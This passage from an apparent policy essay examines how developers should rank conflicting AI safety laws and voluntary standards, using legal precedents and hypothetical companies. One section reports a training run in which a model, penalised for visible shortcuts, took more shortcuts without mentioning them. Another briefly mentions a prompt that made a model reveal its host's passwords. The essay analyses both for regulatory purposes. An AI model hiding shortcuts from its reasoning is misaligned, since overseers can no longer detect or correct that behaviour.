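Governments have tried mutual recognition before, with security certificates for computer products. In the early 1990s, a company selling a firewall could face separate security evaluations in the United States, Canada and Europe. The governments merged their rules into the Common Criteria, whose first version appeared in 1996. In October 1998, the United States, Canada, Britain, France and Germany agreed to accept one another's certificates. About 30 countries now take part.

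Under the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating computer security, an evaluator examines a product at one of seven levels. A higher level means a more thorough examination, not necessarily a more secure product. Windows 2000 earned a level 4 certificate in 2002, but its evaluation assumed fairly cooperative users and no determined attackers, and Microsoft repeatedly had to fix serious flaws. An AI safety certificate could mislead buyers in the same way if the developer chose which attackers to consider.

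At first, the countries recognised certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they cut this to level 2 for most products, partly because laboratories in different countries didn't reach comparable results at the higher levels. They made an exception for products evaluated against detailed requirements and tests that experts from several countries had written together for that type of product. A group of European countries continued to recognise higher levels among themselves, up to level 7 for products such as smart cards.

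The arrangement clearly saved companies from repeating evaluations. But the countries took 16 years to correct the level they started with, and AI regulators need to move faster than that. Recognition also worked best for narrow products with shared tests, such as smart cards. A general-purpose model has far more uses than a smart card, and it may change every few months, whereas a Common Criteria certificate normally lasts five years.

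The older Common Criteria are also becoming part of newer EU rules. Since February 2025, the EU has run its own certification scheme based on them. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, high-risk systems certified under an EU cybersecurity scheme are presumed to meet the Act's cybersecurity requirement as far as the certificate covers it, once the Official Journal cites the scheme.

### The weakest rule and the cost of duplicated work

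Critics of harmonisation fear that regulators who want one rule will settle on the weakest. Whether they do depends on how they write the recognition. Let s_i be the strictness of rule i on some point. A developer that has to obey every rule must reach

max(s_i).

If every regulator accepts compliance with any one of the rules, the developer needs to reach only

min(s_i).

New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. If each state accepted the other's deadline without conditions, every developer could take 15 days. If each instead accepted only equivalent or stricter rules, a condition like California's, then California could accept the 72-hour deadline but New York couldn't accept the 15-day one. Developers would then have to meet only the 72-hour deadline, and New York's stricter rule would not be weakened.

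Duplicated work also costs money, and the burden is heavier for smaller companies. If each extra set of rules costs $1 million a year in lawyers, staff and paperwork, five sets would take 1 percent of revenue at a company that earns $500 million and 10 percent at one that earns $50 million. The American laws exempt the smaller company from most of their duties, but the EU's threshold for systemic risk depends on computing power instead of revenue. The lost testing time may be a bigger problem than the money, because few people know how to test a frontier model and rewriting results for another regulator takes them away from that work.

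Some duplication is useful, however. Two regulators that read the same report separately may notice different mistakes, just as two independent tests miss fewer dangers than one.

Regulators should therefore harmonise the parts that take effort without adding protection, such as report forms, file formats, the definition of an incident and the units in which companies measure capability. They should be much slower to harmonise limits and checks, as Illinois's audit requirement shows. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* quotes an opponent who complained that the requirement broke the principle of "three states all following the same framework". It does, and it will cost developers money, but if the three states had insisted on identical laws, none of them would be about to find out whether yearly audits work. The audits begin in 2028, and from January 2029 the state's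 emergency agency must report each year on AI safety incidents and recommend any changes to the law.

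## Which standard should come first

Harmonisation removes some conflicts between AI safety standards, but others remain. A *precedence rule* determines which of two standards a developer should follow when it can't fully follow both. Lawyers, governments and companies use at least seven such rules, and each leads to a bad choice, or no choice, in some situation that AI developers already face.

A developer should put binding law before voluntary standards, then use whatever freedom the law leaves to prevent severe and irreversible harm. The other rules mostly help it interpret the laws and standards. It will seldom have to rank two standards, because it can usually satisfy both by giving some audiences more information than others, following the stricter limit, or waiting.

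### How courts decide whether two laws conflict

American courts start by asking whether a company can obey both laws. In *Florida Lime & Avocado Growers, Inc. v. Paul* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court found that Florida's avocado growers could, by picking their fruit later. The Court also gave an example of a real conflict. If federal rules had banned any avocado with more than 7 percent oil while California banned any with less than 8 percent, no grower could have legally sold an avocado there.

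A drug company later faced a conflict of that kind in *Mutual Pharmaceutical Co., Inc. v. Bartlett* (2013). A generic painkiller had severely injured Karen Bartlett, and a jury awarded her more than $21 million. New Hampshire law in effect required the manufacturer to strengthen the label's warning, but federal law forbade makers of generic drugs to change their labels. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the company couldn't obey both, so federal law overrode the state's rule and Bartlett lost the award.

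State law gives way in such cases because the US Constitution makes federal law supreme. Congress can write this displacement, called *preemption*, into a statute. Courts can also infer it when a company can't obey both laws, when a state law obstructs Congress's goals, or when Congress meant to regulate a whole field alone. In the avocado case, the judges wouldn't infer it without persuasive reasons. They also put aside the growers' suggestion that a federal certificate protects a product from stricter state rules. By the same reasoning, a model that passed a voluntary federal test would still have to meet New York's requirements.

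A developer shouldn't stop following a state AI law just because it fits badly with federal policy. California's SB 53 adds to a developer's duties under other laws, but it doesn't apply where federal law preempts it or where it "strictly conflicts" with the developer's contract with a federal body. Because developers negotiate their own contracts, one could agree to a secrecy term with an agency and then cite that term as its reason for not publishing a safety report. The word "strictly" should limit this exception to what the contract actually forbids.

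In *Hartford Fire Insurance v. California* (1993), American states accused London reinsurers, which insure other insurers, of conspiring to restrict pollution cover in the United States. The reinsurers answered that British law allowed what they had done. The U.S. Supreme Court found no conflict, because British law didn't *require* them to do it. AI developers can use the same test and ask whether they can comply with both standards. SB 53 doesn't require a company to assess harmful manipulation, but it doesn't forbid the assessment either, so a signatory of the Code can't use SB 53 as an excuse for skipping it.

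A company has a better excuse for breaking American law if foreign law compels it to. Even then, according to Transnational Litigation Blog's *Throwback Thursday*, it must show that it would probably face severe sanctions for disobeying the foreign law and that it tried in good faith to avoid the conflict. A developer that never asked either government for help would struggle to show that it had tried in good faith.

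### Binding law before voluntary standards

Breaking a law can lead to fines or prison, and the people who pass laws answer to voters, unlike most standards committees. Those are good reasons to put law first. The rule gives a clear answer on child abuse imagery. The Code calls for state-of-the-art testing, but criminal law forbids the most direct test, so the developer doesn't run it.

Putting law first doesn't help when both standards are laws. It can also lead a developer to treat its own frontier safety policy as voluntary, even though California can fine the company for breaking it.

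Under international rules for companies, a conflicting law doesn't entirely release a company from a voluntary standard. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, publishes voluntary Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises that can ask for more than the law does. The 2011 text in OECD Watch's *Chapter I Paragraph 2* makes obeying domestic law a company's first obligation. Where that law conflicts with the Guidelines, the company should still follow them as far as it legally can. The 2023 edition, also reproduced by OECD Watch, adds that a government's failure to uphold these standards doesn't reduce what companies should do.

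The United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the UN Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give similar guidance. Principle 23 says that companies should comply with local law and look for ways to honour human rights when the two conflict. The commentary adds that companies should be able to demonstrate their efforts.

The developer that can't test its image model directly should therefore run every lawful substitute test and look for an authorised tester. The law rules out one method, but the purpose of the Code's testing requirement still applies.

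### The strictest requirement

When standards differ only in strictness, as New York's and California's reporting deadlines do, a developer can meet all of them by following the strictest. This is also the easiest rule to apply, because staff can follow one procedure everywhere.

Developers can't resolve a conflict by following the stricter standard when each standard is strict about something different. For example, strict security would keep outside evaluators away from a model's weights even though strict testing would give them deep access, so neither standard is stricter overall.

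The strictest rule can also make a model more dangerous. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google on 13 October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning, the working it produces before its answer. A model can avoid such a penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by writing about them less, and training can reward both. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

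Suppose one standard required developers to penalise every sign of a shortcut, while another required them to leave written reasoning alone so that it stayed useful for monitoring. The first would look stricter, and a company that adopted it could report a large fall in admitted shortcuts, but it would lose much of its ability to detect the ones its models didn't admit. The run was a single accident, so its exact figures may not apply to other models, but the same incentive exists wherever developers penalise what a model writes about its behaviour. Google cited the run as an example of why it doesn't penalise written reasoning.

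A developer should ask how a strict rule will change what people or models do. The changes are usually harmless for a reporting deadline, but they may be harmful for a rule that penalises visible signs of a problem.

### The more specific text and the later one

Lawyers have long preferred a specific rule to a general one, because whoever wrote the specific rule probably had the case in mind. The EU applies this idea to cybersecurity. Its NIS2 directive covers many industries, while its DORA regulation covers banks and other financial firms. According to Recital 28 of NIS2, DORA's provisions on managing risks and reporting incidents apply to those firms instead of the directive's. DORA contains a matching clause, so a bank's lawyers can find the answer in either law.

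In its guidelines on the directive, the European Commission (2023) explains that a sector's own requirements replace the general ones only if they are at least equivalent in effect. An industry therefore can't escape a strict general law by getting lawmakers to pass a weaker one of its own.

A more specific text should override a general one only when both have equal legal rank. Larch may use applicants' ethnicity to test its hiring tool because Article 4a of the AI Act is more specific than the GDPR's general restriction. For Alder, the company whose rival published a stronger model, the Code's exemption from weight security is more specific than the AI Act's general duty of cybersecurity, but a voluntary code can't cancel a duty in a statute.

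The same limit applies to choosing the *later* text. The reasons for choosing it are that a legislature passing a new law presumably knows about its old one, and that rules about AI go out of date quickly. *Governing Frontier AI* (Tran, 2025) notes that California's technology department must recommend updates to SB 53 every year so that the law doesn't fall behind. A provider of hiring tools that chooses the later text will correctly follow the Digital Omnibus's deadline of December 2027 instead of the original one.

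But a later text from a different body may not override the earlier one. The 2025 executive order on "woke AI" didn't repeal the civil rights statute that protects job applicants. Dates are also a poor guide to a company's own policy, because if the later version always won, Cedar could weaken its framework on Sunday and rely on the new version on Monday. Two texts can also have the same date. EU lawmakers adopted DORA and NIS2 on 14 December 2022, and the European Union (2022) published both in one issue of its Official Journal. A bank can't use their dates to decide which one to follow, so it has to rely on the clauses that rank them.

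### The body that knows most about the hazard

A company that builds chatbots knows little about nuclear weapons, so it should accept the National Nuclear Security Administration's judgement about whether a model's answer on the subject is dangerous. Few people would object to deferring to experts here.

The people who know most about a product often sell it, which can bias the standards they write. In the avocado case, a committee made up only of South Florida growers and handlers drafted the federal ripeness rules each year. The U.S. Supreme Court noted that the Secretary of Agriculture had apparently always adopted the dates, sizes and weights the committee recommended. The growers surely knew more about avocados than California's legislators did, but they also had a financial interest in the rules. Company employees who sit on AI standards committees are in a similar position.

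Experts can also disagree. At the trial, experts disputed whether oil content or picking date better measured ripeness, and the Supreme Court declined to decide which test was better.

Some questions aren't technical. A statistician can prove that Larch's hiring tool can't equalise three error rates at once, but not which of those rates Larch owes it to applicants to equalise. Developers should defer to independent experts on how likely and how bad a harm is, but expertise alone doesn't entitle anyone to decide how much risk other people must accept.

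### Preventing severe and irreversible harm

The best reason to give special priority to preventing severe and irreversible harm is that a developer can file a late report the next day, but it can't bring back the dead or recover published model weights. Principle 23 of the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights similarly says companies should treat the risk of contributing to gross human rights abuses as a matter of legal compliance wherever they operate.

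If Alder can't tell whether its rival's release has ended its duty to protect the weights, this rule gives a clearer answer than the Code does. Keeping the protection costs some money, but Alder should keep it because dropping it too early could put a dangerous model in a criminal's hands for good.

The rule is much less useful for ordinary harms. Larch's first version wrongly rejects a quarter of the qualified applicants from an ethnic minority. No one dies, and most of those rejected will eventually find other work, but the harm is serious and probably unlawful. A company that looked only for catastrophes would overlook it.

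A developer could also use an imagined catastrophe to justify almost anything. It could hide a theft from regulators because a leak might help attackers, or rush out a model because a careless rival might otherwise win. Anthropic's argument for replacing its promise to pause is a serious version of the second argument. It may be correct, but a company that stands to gain from the conclusion shouldn't be the only judge of it. Developers should therefore use the rule only to choose among lawful options. If a developer believes that obeying a law would lead to deaths, it should take its evidence to the authority or court that can lift the requirement.

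### The company's own published promise

Customers, employees and governments plan around what a company says it will do. If Cedar has promised in its framework to filter biology questions, it should keep the filter until it has changed the framework openly, with time for people to object. California law already largely reflects this view.

A developer's published safety promises work well as a minimum standard, but they shouldn't be the only basis for a decision. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra under an alignment standard that was stricter than anything clearly stated in its public frameworks. If it had considered only its published promises, it might have released the model. A promise also can't authorise something illegal. For example, a policy of publishing every test result wouldn't protect a company that published nuclear secrets.

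A permission isn't a promise, so Cedar breaks its word to nobody if it declines to use its clause about rivals.

### When waiting resolves the conflict

No AI safety standard requires a company to release a model, though a contract with a customer might. A developer that doesn't know whether it may release a model can therefore usually wait, and waiting complies with almost every prohibition. For example, Cedar violates no safety standard if it keeps its unfiltered model off the market for two weeks while it asks the AI Office a question.

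*Bartlett* seems to count against this, because the U.S. Supreme Court refused to accept that the company could obey both laws by taking the painkiller off the market. In its briefing *Supreme Court Rejects ‘Stop-Selling’ Argument in Conflict Preemption Cases*, the law firm Ballard Spahr interprets the decision as covering other industries too. Justice Breyer, dissenting, thought the company could literally comply with both laws by leaving New Hampshire or paying damages.

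But the judges were deciding whether a state's rule could stand, not what a careful company should do while two rules are unclear. They also did not address the rare case in which a law requires a company to take a product off the market. The Code comes close to that case when a model's risks are unacceptable. Waiting for an answer is also much less drastic than leaving a market permanently.

Waiting doesn't satisfy a duty to report or disclose. The deadline for reporting a stolen model, for example, keeps running whether or not the company ever sells the model. Waiting also doesn't help when a model is already on sale, because people keep using it. The developer then has to restrict or withdraw the model, which affects people who depend on it.

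The main objection is that delay has costs. Defenders with early access to Claude Mythos Preview used it to find flaws in critical software, and a longer wait would have left those flaws open. A rough calculation shows when waiting is worth it. Let B be the benefit lost by waiting, H the damage from the accident the developer fears, and d the amount by which waiting lowers the chance of that accident. Waiting is worthwhile if

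d × H > B.

If waiting a month costs the developer $20 million and an accident would cause $1 billion in damage, waiting is worth the cost only if it lowers the chance of the accident by more than 2 percentage points. If the accident would cause $100 billion in damage, the threshold is 0.02 points. The developer knows its own losses well but has a reason to underestimate the damage and how much waiting would reduce the risk, so someone outside the company should check those two estimates.

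Delay may also let a less careful developer take the lead. This is a much stronger objection to a long pause by one company than to a short one. CAISI estimated that one leading open model was about four months behind closed ones in hacking, so a two-week wait would use up about 12 percent of that lead. But a closed rival might be only days behind, in which case even a short wait could lose a company first place. Whether that makes anyone less safe depends on what the rival does next, so the company should have evidence about that before relying on this argument.

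A delay is easiest to defend if the developer can say what it expects to learn and when it will decide. Otherwise, waiting for safety reasons can become a way to avoid the question.

### An order for applying the rules

A developer could instead weigh every consideration anew in each conflict. American courts tried this for conflicts with foreign law, and it worked poorly. In the reinsurance case, the trial judge weighed seven factors and dismissed the claims, then the appeals court weighed the same seven and reinstated them. In the Supreme Court, Justice Scalia's dissent used a similar list, and Transnational Litigation Blog points out that, for two of the factors, he quoted only the parts that favoured Britain. A company with a launch date has more reason than a judge to weigh the factors selectively.

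A fixed order leaves less room for this. The following one uses each rule where it works best:

1. The developer writes down the facts and lists every standard that applies on that date, noting whether each one requires, forbids, permits or merely requests something. Nannini and colleagues, who propose a twelve-step compliance sequence for providers of AI agents, likewise treat an exhaustive inventory as the basic task. Theirs covers an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects.
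2. It reads the exceptions, and any clause that ranks one text above another.
3. It looks for a course that meets every duty, including a short wait or a confidential report. It also checks that this course won't defeat the purpose of one of the rules, as the penalty in Google's training run did.
4. If it can't find one, it asks the regulators in writing before the deadline and proposes a solution.
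5. If no answer comes in time, it puts binding law before voluntary standards. Between two laws from the same legislature, it follows the more specific and then the later. Between the laws of two countries, it chooses the course least likely to cause severe and irreversible harm, keeps any breach as small and short as possible, and tells the regulator whose rule it couldn't follow.
6. Among the lawful options that remain, it chooses the one that best prevents severe and irreversible harm, using the judgement of independent experts. It keeps its published promises and honours the standard that lost as far as it can.
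7. It records the decision, the reasons, who made it and when to review it, and publishes as much of this as is safe.

Asking a regulator is worthwhile, even though the answer may be slow or informal and a company may fear that the question will invite an investigation. A dated letter is good evidence that the company tried to comply, and a regulator that receives the same question from several companies may fix the rule.

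The safety framework is the natural place to publish a procedure for deciding which standard comes first. California law, like Illinois law, requires a large developer's framework to describe its approach to incorporating outside standards and best practices. It doesn't require the developer to rank them, so a vague sentence might be enough. A developer that publishes an order has to follow it or risk a fine, which makes it harder to invent a convenient one during an emergency.

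### A theft, a police request and a researcher

Suppose an American company called Rowan has signed the Code. On Monday 7 June 2027, it discovers that a thief copied its best model's weights over the weekend. The thief took nothing else, and nobody has been hurt, so Rowan doesn't have to file an incident report with California, New York or Illinois.

On Tuesday the FBI asks Rowan to tell nobody about the theft until 28 June. Its agents are watching a server that holds the stolen weights and hope to catch the thief returning to it. But the Code requires Rowan to report the theft to the AI Office by Saturday 12 June. Rowan has also promised, in its own framework, to tell customers about any theft of weights within 30 days.

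A researcher who tested the model under Measure 3.5 of the Code also told Rowan, on 3 May, about a prompt that made the model reveal passwords for the computers it ran on. The thief seems to have used the same method. Rowan finished repairing the flaw only on Tuesday, five weeks after learning of it. Rowan can normally delay publication for 30 business days, which end on Monday 14 June if public holidays are ignored. The researcher wants to publish that day.

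Of these duties, only the report to the AI Office is both required and urgent. The FBI's request isn't backed by a court order. The researcher may publish but doesn't have to. Rowan has until 7 July to keep the promise to customers, so staying silent until 28 June wouldn't break it.

EU law requires the AI Office to keep such reports confidential, so filing one shouldn't alert the thief. Rowan asks the FBI to confirm in writing that its request doesn't cover regulators. The FBI agrees, as long as the report leaves out the server's address. Rowan files on Friday, tells the AI Office that it left out one detail and why, and offers to supply the address through a secure channel. If the FBI had refused, Rowan should still have filed, because the reporting duty takes priority over a request.

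The researcher is harder to deal with, because Rowan has a selfish reason to want silence. Publication would show that Rowan had known about the flaw for weeks. But the FBI says publication on 14 June would tell the thief that Rowan had found the way in, so Rowan can argue that more delay is exceptionally necessary. It asks the researcher for 14 more days and, with the FBI's permission, explains that the police are involved. It also gives the AI Office its full reasons, so that somebody neutral can check that it isn't just protecting its reputation. If the researcher refuses, Rowan should accept the refusal instead of suing someone who has already waited six weeks.

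Other developers may have the same flaw, and if their weights were stolen, nobody could recover them either. Rowan therefore warns them on Tuesday, describing the flaw but not the theft. No law requires this warning, so Rowan bases the decision on the rule about irreversible harm.

| Date | What is at stake | What Rowan does |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 8 June | The FBI's request; other developers' models | Asks whether the request covers regulators; warns other developers about the flaw |
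| Friday 11 June | The report due on Saturday | Files it confidentially with the AI Office |
| Monday 14 June | The researcher's right to publish | Has asked for a delay until 28 June, and given the AI Office its reasons |
| Monday 28 June | The end of the FBI's request | Tells customers and the public; the researcher publishes |

If a journalist asks about a theft on 20 June, Rowan can decline to comment. It shouldn't deny the theft, because SB 53 bans materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, and the exception for good-faith statements wouldn't cover a deliberate lie.

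The answer changes if an American court orders Rowan to tell nobody, including foreign regulators. Rowan should immediately ask the court to allow a confidential report to the AI Office. If the court hasn't agreed by Saturday, Rowan should obey the order, since defying it could bring severe penalties and the five-day deadline comes from a voluntary code. It should tell the AI Office whatever the order permits, even if it can say only that a legal restriction has delayed a report. The AI Act separately requires Rowan to report serious incidents without undue delay, so the AI Office could still find a breach. Rowan's best defence would be its written request to the court, filed before the deadline.
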